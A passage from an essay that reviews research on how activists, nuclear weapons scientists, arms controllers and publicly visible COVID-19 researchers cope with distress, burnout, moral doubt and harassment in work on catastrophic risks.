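Driscoll interviewed 30 environmental activists in southern California who had been active for at least ten years, and in several cases for 30 or 40. After hearing about the setbacks in their lives, he asked them what kept them going.

All of them spent a lot of time in nature, and many said it restored them. They also limited the attention they gave to bad news. One tried not to let the daily news affect him, and another ignored whole groups of people, such as climate change deniers. Nelson, a lifelong activist, thought constant talk of extinction was "a recipe for an ulcer". Others concentrated on their own households, where they could see results.

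Many of the activists took a long view of success. Sam, an environmental lawyer, worked on cases that lasted up to ten years and had learned to find satisfaction in the work itself, because the outcome might never come. Some built their careers around the cause so they didn't have to choose between activism and earning a living. Roman became an architect because buildings use so many resources. Bradley left a job in alternative energy to study public health after deciding that officials protect coastal water for people, not dolphins.

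Driscoll states that his study doesn't test whether these habits help people to persist. He interviewed only activists who had stayed, and those who quit may have had the same habits.

Total commitment can't by itself explain why some activists stay and others leave, because it appears in both his interviews and the Austrian ones. Hillary, one of the Californians, said that she had no choice but to fight with everything she had. Lilly, who burned out, said that she couldn't just forget about the climate "because this is my life, all of our lives". Victor, another Californian, said that activism was his life and that he could do nothing else. Beppo said almost the same about his activism before he burned out.

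The groups did differ in how they thought about time. Hillary described a fight that involved many people and would take longer than her lifetime. Hazel felt that the movement's demands should have been met 30 years ago. Someone who expects to hand the work on to others may find it easier to stop for the evening. But this is a guess from two small samples that also differ in age, country and type of activism.

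They also differ in money and risk. Driscoll counted careers and ethical shopping as activism, and his interviewees, some of them clearly wealthy, included a Hollywood actress, a yoga teacher and the head of an organic food company. Lilly lived on a student stipend and Beppo on unemployment benefit, and both belonged to a movement whose members risked arrest. Having a salary and no risk of arrest might help anyone stay in activism longer.

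The Californians did not mention organisations when they explained what had protected them, and Driscoll takes this as a sign that organisations fail their members. They may have left organisations out partly because he asked "what keeps you going?", which invites a personal answer. He also cites research on the Catholic peace movement, where fewer people left when organisations helped with family responsibilities and held rituals that brought members together.

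Ignoring bad news is also risky, because an activist who filters out every setback may spend ten years on a tactic that doesn't work. Beppo's doubts helped to end his involvement, but they were about strategy, and others in the movement should want to hear such doubts. How long people stay is a poor measure of how well they are doing or how much they achieve.

### How activism can improve well-being

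Many human rights activists face surveillance, arrest and physical attack. *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism*, Nah's study of 407 people in five countries, found that participants felt guilty about looking after themselves but also said that activism contributed to their well-being. Lord and colleagues likewise cite research on an environmental campaign in which taking part gave people a sense of community and power.

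Much of the benefit seems to come from other activists. Chanelle Helm, who co-founded Black Lives Matter in Louisville, told VICE that she feels burned out at the end of every day but loves joking and sharing memes with the other organisers. Abdullah said that the comfort of community was one of the few things that drew them back. Hazel gave activism as the main reason for recovering from burnout, and added with a laugh that this was not very healthy.

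None of this proves that activism makes people happier. Cheerful, healthy people may be more likely to join a campaign and stay in it, so surveys of current activists could exaggerate the benefits, just as interviews with burned-out activists exaggerate the harm. A campaign with more volunteers than it can train at once could test the effect of activism by randomly choosing who starts now and who waits six months, then comparing the two groups before the second one starts.

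The same friendships can also make it harder to rest. When Lord interviewed Rose, she had not been to a meeting for months and had lost touch with everyone. She wanted to go back because she missed them, but she said that going back also stressed her. Her group seems to have had no way to stay friends with someone who wasn't working. Telling an activist like Rose to take a break means asking her to give up most of her company when she needs it most.

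## How nuclear weapons scientists live with their work

Climate scientists, aid workers and activists often say their work distresses them. The American nuclear weapons designers whom the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied from the late 1980s onwards mostly felt at ease, although they were building bombs that could destroy cities. Their calm suggests that people can work on a catastrophic risk without suffering for it, but whether others should follow their example depends on what made them calm.

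### The scientists who built the first bombs

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs. They tested one in July 1945, and American planes dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, said in a 1947 lecture that physicists had "known sin". On television in 1965, he recalled that after the test a few people laughed, a few cried and most were silent.

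Richard Feynman joined the Manhattan Project before he had finished his doctorate. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he writes that he didn't worry about big decisions, as people in higher positions did. He celebrated the Trinity test by playing drums on a jeep, while his colleague Robert Wilson sat moping about the terrible thing they had made. Feynman explained that he and the others had started for a good reason, then enjoyed the hard work so much that they stopped thinking. He became gloomy himself after the war, when he saw people building a bridge and thought it was pointless.

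Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, remembered seeing aerial photographs of Hiroshima. The city was devastated, he said in a recorded interview, "and we were devastated as well". According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, he and his wife Rose guessed that they had five or perhaps ten years before the same happened to the whole world. At 88, he wrote in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that he felt intense relief that nobody had used the weapons since, and horror that countries had built tens of thousands of them.

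In a 1980 interview, *Why Did We Have to Win It Twice?*, Bernard Feld, another graduate student on the project, expressed few reservations about building the bomb or dropping it on Hiroshima, but profound ones about dropping a second on Nagasaki.

These men mostly spoke decades later, and they are too few to show how common any reaction was. But Feynman and Bethe both describe distress that came after the work was finished, so a survey of Los Alamos in June 1945 might have found a cheerful, busy workforce.

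### Gusterson at Livermore

Gusterson was once an activist for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he had debated a weapons designer at a high school and was shocked to find that he liked him. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, a California town whose laboratory had designed nuclear weapons since 1952. He stayed for more than two years and published his findings in 1996 in a book, *Nuclear Rites*.

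Gusterson's first contact was a student's father, who told him to take out his notebook and talked about his own life for three hours. Gusterson asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. He shared houses with laboratory employees, ate in the cafeteria, joined the singles' group and the basketball and baseball teams, and went to a different church each Sunday. He could not watch people do secret work, so the study depends on interviews, as Yee (1998) points out in *Nuclear Rites*, a review of the book. The book ends with 14 pages of comments from nine of the people in it, which gave them a chance to object to how he had described them.

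Many of the weapons scientists Gusterson met were liberals who had marched against the Vietnam War or for civil rights. He had expected conservatives who feared communism, and he met some of those too, including a man who had escaped from North Korea. About three-quarters of his interviewees were active Christians, mostly from moderate churches. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* applies that figure to weapons scientists in general, which is risky because Gusterson looked for contacts in church and so probably met a disproportionate number of Christians.

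Most of these people believed that nuclear weapons prevent war by making it too dangerous to start one. One man thought ordinary weapons were immoral because armies actually use them, and preferred to design hydrogen bombs because he was sure nobody would ever use them. McMaster University's *Writing Problems* retells the case of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American warhead designer whose aunt had radiation sickness after Hiroshima. Sylvia said she joined the laboratory partly because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on, and she felt she was protecting children.

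Hugh DeWitt, a critic inside the laboratory, also thought his colleagues were calm. He had worked at Livermore as a physicist since 1957, though never on weapons design, and had publicly opposed the arms race since the mid-1970s. In *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989), he wrote that most staff regarded deterrence as sufficient justification for their careers. He put more weight than Gusterson did on high pay, job security and the fun of a technical puzzle, and thought that the designers rarely considered how their bombs might be used.

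### Secrecy, jokes and nuclear tests

Gusterson argued that people's calm came partly from the laboratory, which changed what they felt after they arrived. A passage from his book, reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, an anti-nuclear organisation, describes how the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements".

Secrecy affected how weapons scientists lived with their work. New staff had to pass a long security investigation, which made them proud to belong but wary of doing anything suspect, such as going to a peace meeting. They couldn't discuss their projects at home. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) describes a wife who first learned what her husband was working on when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Designers with doubts could discuss them in detail only with others who had chosen the same job.

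The scientists also spoke about death in detached language. Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that they called a bomb a "device" and described its victims as carbonised rather than burned. They preferred metaphors of birth, and he wondered whether this was a form of denial. The scientists replied that people talk this way about any creative work. They also joked about themselves. When Gusterson presented his research, a hydrogen bomb designer turned up in a loincloth and shook a rattle inside a goat's head whenever he made a point.

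Nuclear tests mattered most to designers, who competed for a place on the test schedule. The winners spent up to 18 months preparing, working 70 or 80 hours a week towards the end. Engineers lowered the device into a deep hole in the Nevada desert, with instruments that had to measure the explosion in the instant before it destroyed them. They filled in the hole and retreated to a control room, where the designers watched needles flicker on a screen. Within a few hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater. If the bomb had exploded with the predicted force, the designer knew he had understood it.

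According to Gusterson, this experience taught designers that they controlled the weapons. He thought their confidence spread to deterrence as a whole, so that each successful test made them feel that deterrence worked too. Tests in Nevada gave the designers excellent feedback on the physics of their bombs, but couldn't show how a frightened leader in Moscow would behave in a crisis. Almost their only evidence that deterrence worked was that no nuclear war had happened yet.

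Gusterson changed too. He had often had nightmares about nuclear war, but they stopped after he had spent years among the designers. The Cold War ended during the same years, which may also have eased his fear. He told Caldicott in 2008 that the United States was violating its promise to disarm, so he had come to share the designers' ease but not most of their politics. This suggests that the company people keep can reduce their fear without changing their political views, though he is only one case.

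Some things did trouble the designers. Many felt empty after a test. Wives described themselves as "science widows", and children felt they had lost a parent for months. In 1982 and 1983 police arrested about 2,300 protesters at Livermore, some of whom had compared the laboratories to Auschwitz. Scientists who were Christians suffered when local churches condemned their work. When the government stopped nuclear testing in 1992, designers told Gusterson they felt thrown away, and one put up a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food".

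### Lifton's explanation: psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and came to a much less flattering view of nuclear calm. He called it psychic numbing, which Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* quotes him as defining as a diminished capacity to feel. Lifton (2001), in *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age*, sets out the argument for the public as a whole. It has four premises:

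1. Any honest thinking about nuclear weapons has to start from what they do to people, which Hiroshima's survivors experienced as close to the end of the world.
2. Humans have inborn fear reactions that protect them, as when someone jumps out of the way of a car.
3. Nuclear war is so vast and remote a threat that these reactions fail, so people know about the weapons without feeling afraid.
4. People who don't feel afraid won't do enough to reduce the danger.

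The first two points are hard to dispute. The third depends on fear being the correct response, which the designers deny. If deterrence makes nuclear war very unlikely, a designer may be calm because the risk is low, like a passenger on an airliner. The fourth is only partly right, because fear can also make the danger worse. The Los Alamos scientists built the bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first.

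For people who work with nuclear weapons, Lifton added a second mechanism called doubling, in which a person develops a separate self for work. In *The Nazi Doctors*, he imagines a gentle physicist, devoted to his family, whose "nuclear-weapons self" makes bombs and argues for them. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) applies the idea to nuclear strategists. The second self still has a conscience but sees building the weapons as a duty, so the strategist feels no guilt. Colleagues who share the same assumptions make this easier.

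Lifton took the idea of doubling from his research on doctors at Auschwitz, though he said he wasn't equating strategists with them. He and Eric Markusen developed the comparison in a later book, *The Genocidal Mentality*. Kirkus Reviews found it insightful but not fully persuasive. Bethe (1990) objected in his review that politics probably motivated weapons scientists more than psychology did, citing the race against Germany and the later fear of a Russian hydrogen bomb.

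Lifton also used the idea of numbing to explain a different group from the one he studied. Lifton (2025) describes numbing as alternating with anxiety in people who have been through a trauma. A Hiroshima survivor goes numb to things she has seen, but a weapons designer at Livermore may never have pictured them. That would be a failure of imagination rather than suppressed horror.

### How to tell numbness from conviction

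A numb designer and a sincerely convinced one might give the same answers in an interview. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look for differences like those in this table.

| Situation | A numb designer | A convinced designer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks what a bomb does to a human body | Changes the subject or gives only technical details | Describes it plainly and still supports the work |
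| News breaks that a false alarm nearly started a war | Hardly reacts | Worries more, because deterrence looks weaker |
| A disaster kills thousands of people abroad | Feels less than other physicists do | Feels about as much as they do |
| The designer retires and leaves the group | May become distressed | Changes little |

The third row follows from Lifton's claim that people who become numb to nuclear weapons also become numb to other suffering. It is probably the easiest to test, because researchers could compare weapons designers with university physicists of the same age.

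Gusterson's evidence is mainly relevant to the first row. Most of his interviewees mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing, which fits numbing. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who are sure nobody will use a weapon see little reason to dwell on its victims. Sylvia is harder for Lifton to explain, since she knew about radiation sickness from her own family and concluded that she should help keep the weapons safe. He could answer that her working self had taken over. But no observation could count against his theory if calm is taken as proof of numbness and distress as proof that the fear was there all along.

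Gusterson also interviewed three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One called the result interesting and spectacular. The second had a heavy feeling and continuing misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. The explosion may have broken through his numbness, or given him his first real information about what he was making. His fear followed direct experience of an explosion, and by the time Gusterson arrived, all American tests were underground.

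The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had written about another nuclear weapons site, liked Gusterson's book but complained that it never says who is right. In the reviewer's account, Gusterson describes how designers silence their doubts, then retreats into theories that treat the two sides as having competing versions of the truth. His restraint confused MIT News, which reports that he views the work as "important and honorable", although in the passage it quotes he is describing what the scientist he debated believed.

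The complaint is fair of the book, but in his interview with Caldicott, Gusterson judges the designers quite freely and says that they have a "stunted imagination" about politics. His method could not have settled whether deterrence works anyway, because it shows only how people came to believe in it, and a belief that a laboratory has drilled into its staff may still be true.

### Low morale at Los Alamos and Livermore

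At least after the Cold War, weapons scientists were miserable mostly because of their own management and government. Scientists told Gusterson, in *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), that morale was the worst in the laboratory's seven-decade history. Few of them can have remembered that whole period, and nobody seems to have measured morale, but the events he describes would have upset almost anyone.

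In 1999 officials accused Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying for China. He spent 278 days in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges. He had copied secret computer codes, but there was no evidence that he had given them to anyone. In the summer of 2000 two secret disks went missing and turned up behind a copying machine. FBI agents gave scientists lie-detector tests and dragged some of them out of bed at night for questioning. The American Institute of Physics quotes an official inquiry that found a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity.

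Gusterson visited that summer and found one of the country's most senior warhead designers stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report, in case the last page fell off. He was dejected because he was supposed to be checking that a warhead worked. If he believed that reliable warheads prevent war, his dejection was close to moral distress, and people who consider his work immoral can still recognise it.

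Four years later, after a report of more missing disks and an accident in which a laser injured a student's eye, the director, Pete Nanos, shut the laboratory down. The Los Alamos physicist Brad Lee Holian (2004), in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, notes that investigators had barely started work. Nanos called his staff "cowboys and buttheads", and some operations stopped for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. According to *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary of Gusterson's article, the disks had never existed, and the report resulted from an inventory mistake.

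There is less evidence from Livermore. A panel of advisers met there in August 2013 and reported that it had heard of "increased stress and reduced morale" among technical staff in the weapons programme. *Nuclear Weapons Scientists Are Sad* (Aftergood, 2013) published the passage. The panel didn't say how many people had complained.

The staff blamed more work and fewer resources, and the panel noted that this was at least their perception. Motherboard doubted that money was the problem, because the national weapons budget had risen from $6.87 billion in 2011 to $7.58 billion in 2013. But a larger national budget doesn't mean that a particular team has more to spend. Gusterson reports that a private consortium had taken over both laboratories by then and that the management fee rose tenfold. Costs grew faster than the budget, and many people at Livermore lost their jobs. He adds that managers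 discouraged scientists from raising concerns, which could have reduced the managers' bonuses.

Some designers also had less of the work they loved. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005) follows three generations of them through what Gusterson sees as the decline of their science. By 2012, the number of people still at the laboratories who had exploded a warhead was perhaps in the low teens. Younger designers would have worked on a proposed new warhead, but Congress cancelled it.

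The United States has since started to develop new warheads, including the W87-1 and the W93, and Los Alamos is making plutonium cores again. If the main problem was idleness, morale should have improved, but if it was bad management, the new projects could have just added to the workload. The complaints of 2011 and 2013 are therefore a poor guide to how weapons scientists feel now.

### Why their calm is hard to learn from

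A workforce can be calm because its work is justified. Perhaps the weapons designers understood deterrence better than the protesters did and were right that they were keeping the peace. The institution can also teach people to be calm through secrecy, close teams and the thrill of a successful test. Or the workforce may be calm because the people who were troubled by the work have left.

Some evidence supports the last two. Gusterson's nightmares faded, which suggests that spending time at the laboratory could calm even a visitor. The frightened test witness gave up weapons work, and Donald King, a laboratory administrator, quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos during the war, before the bomb was finished. Others who objected to the work presumably never applied. Gusterson found people to interview through referrals, so he probably missed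 many who had resigned in disgust.

All three explanations can be true at once, but the designers' calm is still very weak evidence of whether they were right. They would have felt the same whether deterrence was sound or the world was merely lucky, because in both cases there was no nuclear war and the tests went well. Distress is no more reliable as a guide, since Bethe expected devastation within ten years and was wrong.

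Livermore's shared jokes, tight-knit teams and clear sense of mission would probably make people in AI safety feel better too. But they would do the same in a laboratory whose work was making a catastrophe more likely, and the people there could not tell from how they felt that their work was doing this.

DeWitt is the most useful example because he stayed for decades and kept arguing. He wrote that his public criticism had done little to help his career, and that people who didn't share the managers' views of the Soviet Union did not reach high positions. A director who wanted to know whether the staff's confidence was deserved would have had to promote some people who disagreed with those views.

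## Strain among arms controllers and anti-nuclear campaigners

Most weapons designers at Livermore believed in their work to the end of their careers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort. He then spent decades campaigning against the weapon he had helped to build.

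### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) called his work on the bomb a traumatic experience. His distress began in early 1939, well before he reached Los Alamos. While still in Poland, he realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and he tried to forget the idea. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes months of anguish over whether to pursue it. In August 1939 he consulted his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found nothing wrong with the physics and refused to tell him what to do, but said that he would not do such work himself.

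Days later Germany invaded Poland. Rotblat, by then back at his job in Liverpool, decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. His reason for working on the bomb therefore depended on Germany being able to build its own. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 and, according to the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, soon saw how much effort the bomb was taking the Americans and doubted that Germany could match it. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat was too shocked to reply and told almost nobody.

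Rotblat grew unhappier over the following months. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he wrote that it was a "great relaxation" to talk about books and politics with a woman who had nothing to do with the project. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

According to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, the intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom the invasion had trapped in Poland and the Nazis murdered at Belzec. He sailed for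 Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat could act on his objection by leaving, but because he had been ordered to keep silent, his departure could not prompt anyone else to reconsider. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. He later said the most common reason they stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

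In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, Lizka suggests that Rotblat found it easier to leave the Manhattan Project because he had worked out his reasons before he joined and was less attached to the group. Lizka recommends writing down, before starting a project, what would make you quit. This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, though one man's case can't show that it works. A reader adds that a few physicists, including Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, refused to join.

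Rotblat's distress continued after he left. He felt betrayed when the United States bombed Japan, and he called for a three-year halt to atomic research. He moved into medical physics so that he could decide how his work was used. The move gave him personal satisfaction, but he grew more worried about the hydrogen bomb. He organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy that 170,000 people visited. In 1957 he became the main organiser of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In his Nobel lecture, *Remember Your Humanity*, Rotblat (1995) said he had never imagined spending the second half of his life trying to avert a danger that science had created.

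His change of career seems to have settled his conscience about his own research, and campaigning gave him something to do about the remaining danger. But for decades he did not want to discuss why he had left, and he wrote the 1985 essay only after an editor pressed him. Even then he could not promise to act differently in a similar war.

### Cohn learns the language of nuclear strategy

Carol Cohn, an American college teacher, went to study nuclear strategists because their detachment appalled her. Unlike Rotblat, who kept thinking about what the bomb was for, she found within weeks that she could stop thinking about its victims.

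In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control that she attended in 1984 with 47 other teachers. She then spent a year at the university centre that employed some of the workshop's experts. There she went to lectures, interviewed graduate students and talked with the "defence intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She liked many of them and found them funny, concerned and decent.

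At first their vocabulary shocked her. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, dead civilians were "collateral damage", and a "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Then she learned to use it herself and found it fun. The acronyms were quick and slangy, and knowing them made her feel like an insider. The more she used the language, the less frightened she was of nuclear war.

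Cohn gives three explanations for her loss of fear. The words were abstract, so they did not bring burned bodies to mind. Mastering them made her feel in control of the weapons too. The language also described war from the viewpoint of those who would launch the missiles, so she did not see herself as a possible victim while speaking it.

She tried going back to plain English, but the experts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she gave up. They dismissed anyone who said "peace" as a soft-headed activist, and the nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. Eventually she could talk about nuclear weapons for days "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them".

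In her view, more vivid words would not have solved the problem, because the theories themselves were about weapons. She quotes an argument that a world of single-warhead missiles would be stable because an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side fires them all, it destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. By this calculation the attacker "ends up worse off", even though it has just hit the other country with 1,000 nuclear bombs.

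Cohn says that hawks and doves alike, including arms controllers, learned the language of nuclear strategy and enjoyed it. She once spent a day or two excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realised with horror that she had forgotten the moral argument. Other newcomers told her that the language soon stops bothering you.

Her paper is strong evidence that this can happen to a person who is on guard against it, but weak evidence about how often it happens or whether the language was the cause. Cohn also spent her days with likeable, unworried people, and repetition alone can dull fear. Gusterson's nightmares stopped at Livermore too, though he had not gone there to learn strategy. Cohn's case also doesn't fit Lifton's psychic numbing very well, because her attention was on puzzles and she doesn't describe fighting off horror.

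Professional distance probably helped Cohn's mood, but it damaged her judgement, since she began to accept assumptions she had rejected before she arrived, such as that nuclear deterrence was desirable in some form. She noticed the damage because she occasionally stepped back and compared her new opinions with her old ones.

### Were anti-nuclear activists more distressed than other people?

Researchers in the 1980s studied how Americans felt about nuclear war and why so few of them did anything about it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of adults and questionnaires given to students. Most people seldom worried about nuclear war, even though about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor, and residents of Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about one in three on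 average.

Fiske compared these ordinary citizens with anti-nuclear activists and with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. The table summarises the differences.

| | Average citizen | Anti-nuclear activist | Survivalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people prevent nuclear war? | Doubts that citizens can | Yes, by acting together | No |
| Would they survive one? | Probably not | No | Yes |
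| How do they feel about it? | Seldom worried | Sometimes more worried and angry, but less hopeless | Not worried |

In some studies, but not all, the activists were more anxious but less hopeless than their neighbours, so whether they looked worse off could have depended on which of the two a questionnaire measured. Survivalists were calm even though they thought war was fairly likely, so worry evidently depended on more than how likely people thought war was.

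Activists also thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail, with screaming people and buildings on fire. Apart from this, they differed most from non-activists in political efficacy, the belief that what they did could influence the government. They also felt that friends and family supported them. Fiske did not consider everyone else irrational or in denial, because it is reasonable for people to get on with their lives if they are right that nothing they do will make a difference.

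None of this shows that activism causes worry or relieves hopelessness. Worry may lead people to become activists, and people who already feel hopeless probably don't take part. *The experiences of nuclear peace activists* found that activists were confident people who tended to act in response to anxiety or conflict, which supports the first possibility.

The research also provides little evidence about people who campaigned for a living. Fiske counted someone as an activist for as little as writing to a member of Congress and giving money to an anti-nuclear group, which is far less work than the 70-hour weeks of activists who burn out. The studies in her review mainly measured feelings about nuclear war, so they don't show whether activists slept badly or had more depression than other people. Several were unpublished papers or conference talks.

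Michaels (2021) describes a group of psychiatrists who studied nuclear anxiety and hoped their findings would help the anti-nuclear movement. Fiske warned at the time that researchers worried about nuclear war might exaggerate how much it disturbed everyone else.

### Joanna Macy's despair workshops

Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, thought the calm of ordinary citizens was the problem. In the late 1970s she began running workshops for people in despair about nuclear weapons and the environment, and she described the method in a 1983 book, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*. She argued that pain about the state of the world is healthy, but that people hide it for fear of breaking down or seeming morbid. She claimed that hiding it takes effort and dulls their other feelings, and that if they express it, they recover that energy and can use it to act.

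The exercises varied, but a workshop usually went through these steps:

1. Participants got to know each other and talked about what had brought them there.
2. They worked in pairs. One person completed an unfinished sentence aloud, for example about the world their children would inherit, while the other listened without replying. Then they swapped.
3. The whole group voiced its feelings. In one exercise, people moved between three rings on the floor, an outer one for reporting facts, a middle one for fear and anger, and an inner one for grief.
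4. The leader presented the pain as a sign that people are connected to each other and to other living things.
5. Each person chose a goal, listed the skills and allies they already had, and decided on a first step.

Macy later reorganised this into a four-stage method called the Work That Reconnects, which begins with gratitude.

Many participants have said they found the workshops moving, but no controlled trial seems to have tested whether people take more action afterwards than they would have anyway. Those who sign up for a weekend workshop on despair about nuclear war are probably already inclined to act.

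The television film *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast in November 1983, provided an accidental test of part of the theory. It showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Dozens of researchers studied its effects, and Fiske summarises their findings. Americans thought about nuclear war more and felt more hopeless about it, whether or not they had watched. The extra attention faded after several weeks. Some people contacted anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information, but there was no large increase in letters to Washington, and no study found a change in people's views on nuclear policy.

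Fear alone therefore led to little action. But the viewers watched at home and nobody asked them to choose a first step, so this doesn't refute Macy. Fiske concluded that frightening messages need to come with something effective people can do. Macy's last step provides that, and the group provides support, so a workshop might lead to action even if the grief in the middle contributed nothing. To test this, an organiser could give some volunteers the full workshop and others only the first and last steps, then count the actions each group had taken six months later.

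Constant contact with despair may not suit campaigners. Helen Caldicott spent the 1980s describing nuclear war to audiences in graphic detail, but she admitted that most of the time she didn't think about it. She baked cakes and sewed for her children as though life would go on.

### Nuclear policy today

Arms controllers have recently seen much of their work undone. The treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A diplomat or analyst who spent 20 years on these agreements could well feel grief similar to that of a marine biologist whose reef has died.

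There seems to be no proper survey of well-being, burnout or departures among people who work in nuclear policy today. Even research on the general public nearly stopped after the Cold War. Princeton SPIA (2026) announced the first review in almost four decades of how individuals respond to nuclear weapons, co-written by Fiske. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, the researcher Kause says that much about the nuclear threat remains unknown, including how it affects mental health and what motivates people to campaign against it.

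First-hand accounts are also scarce, and the few that exist tend to be about ideas rather than working lives. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, Larkin (2025), writing as a postdoctoral fellow, describes how Cohn's paper shaped her career and explains why it is still relevant. This suggests that newcomers still recognise the detachment Cohn described, but it doesn't show whether they are well or plan to stay.

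Money is a more familiar worry in this field. The first Pugwash conference took place only after the businessman Cyrus Eaton agreed to pay for it, and Rotblat spent part of his later life raising funds. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced that it would end that funding. Analysts whose salaries depended on its grants had to find other funders or other jobs.

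If experienced people have left since then, lost funding could explain it as easily as despair over the lapsed treaties. Comparing them with analysts in permanent university posts would help separate the two causes, because those analysts saw the same treaties lapse but their jobs don't depend on grants. If despair were driving people out, these analysts should be leaving in unusual numbers too.

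## Threats against scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19

Some scientists who explained COVID-19 in public received death threats from strangers. Climate scientists had faced hostility for years, but about half of the COVID-19 researchers in one survey said they had never been harassed before the pandemic. The journals Nature and Science both tried to measure how common the threats were and got very different results.

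### Why Nature found 15% and Science 3.5%

In October 2021 Nature published a survey of 321 scientists in 20 countries who had commented on COVID-19 in the media or on social media. Forty-seven (15%) had received death threats, according to The National's *Scientists reveal scale of death threats over Covid-19 comments* (2021). Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out* adds that 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and that six people reported physical attacks.

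Nature and several science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts, emailed the survey invitations. Van Noorden (2021), in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, acknowledges that the respondents selected themselves. Scientists who had received a death threat probably had more reason than most to answer. He doesn't say how many people received the email, so we can't calculate the response rate.

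Science published its own survey in March 2022, in an article by Cathleen O'Grady. The journal wrote to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, and 510 (5.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 38% reported at least one kind of attack, and two had moved to a safe house. NBC News' *Almost 2 in 5 Covid-19 researchers have faced harassment, survey finds* reports that 18 (3.5%) had received death threats. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* reproduces the press release for the survey.

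The gap probably arises mainly because Nature surveyed only people who had spoken in public, while Science wrote to anyone who had published a paper, including many people unknown to the public. If 15% of scientists who speak publicly receive death threats and nobody else does, the 18 threats in Science's survey would mean that about 120 of its 510 respondents, or just under a quarter, had spoken publicly. That share is plausible, so the two surveys may be consistent.

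In the Science survey, researchers who got more attention on social media, in the news or as policy advisers reported more harassment. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Royan, Pendergrast and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 359 American doctors, scientists and trainees recruited through Twitter. Of those who posted public health messages, 70% reported online harassment, compared with 39% of those who didn't.

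Neither journal's figure is a reliable estimate for scientists in general. If none of the 9,075 researchers who did not reply to Science's email had received a death threat, the true rate would be 0.2%, but some of the worst affected may not have replied. The surveys are better evidence that speaking publicly raises the risk than of how large the risk is.

### Distress in people who valued the media work

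More than 40% of Nature's respondents reported emotional or psychological distress after speaking out. Yet 85% said their experiences with the media were always or mostly positive. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter reported both.

The 85% were rating their dealings with the media, and Van Noorden describes them as positive about talking to journalists, "whatever followed". A virologist might enjoy a radio interview and then receive abusive emails. Their answers therefore don't show that scientists found the abuse easy to bear, although they may help explain why many kept giving interviews.

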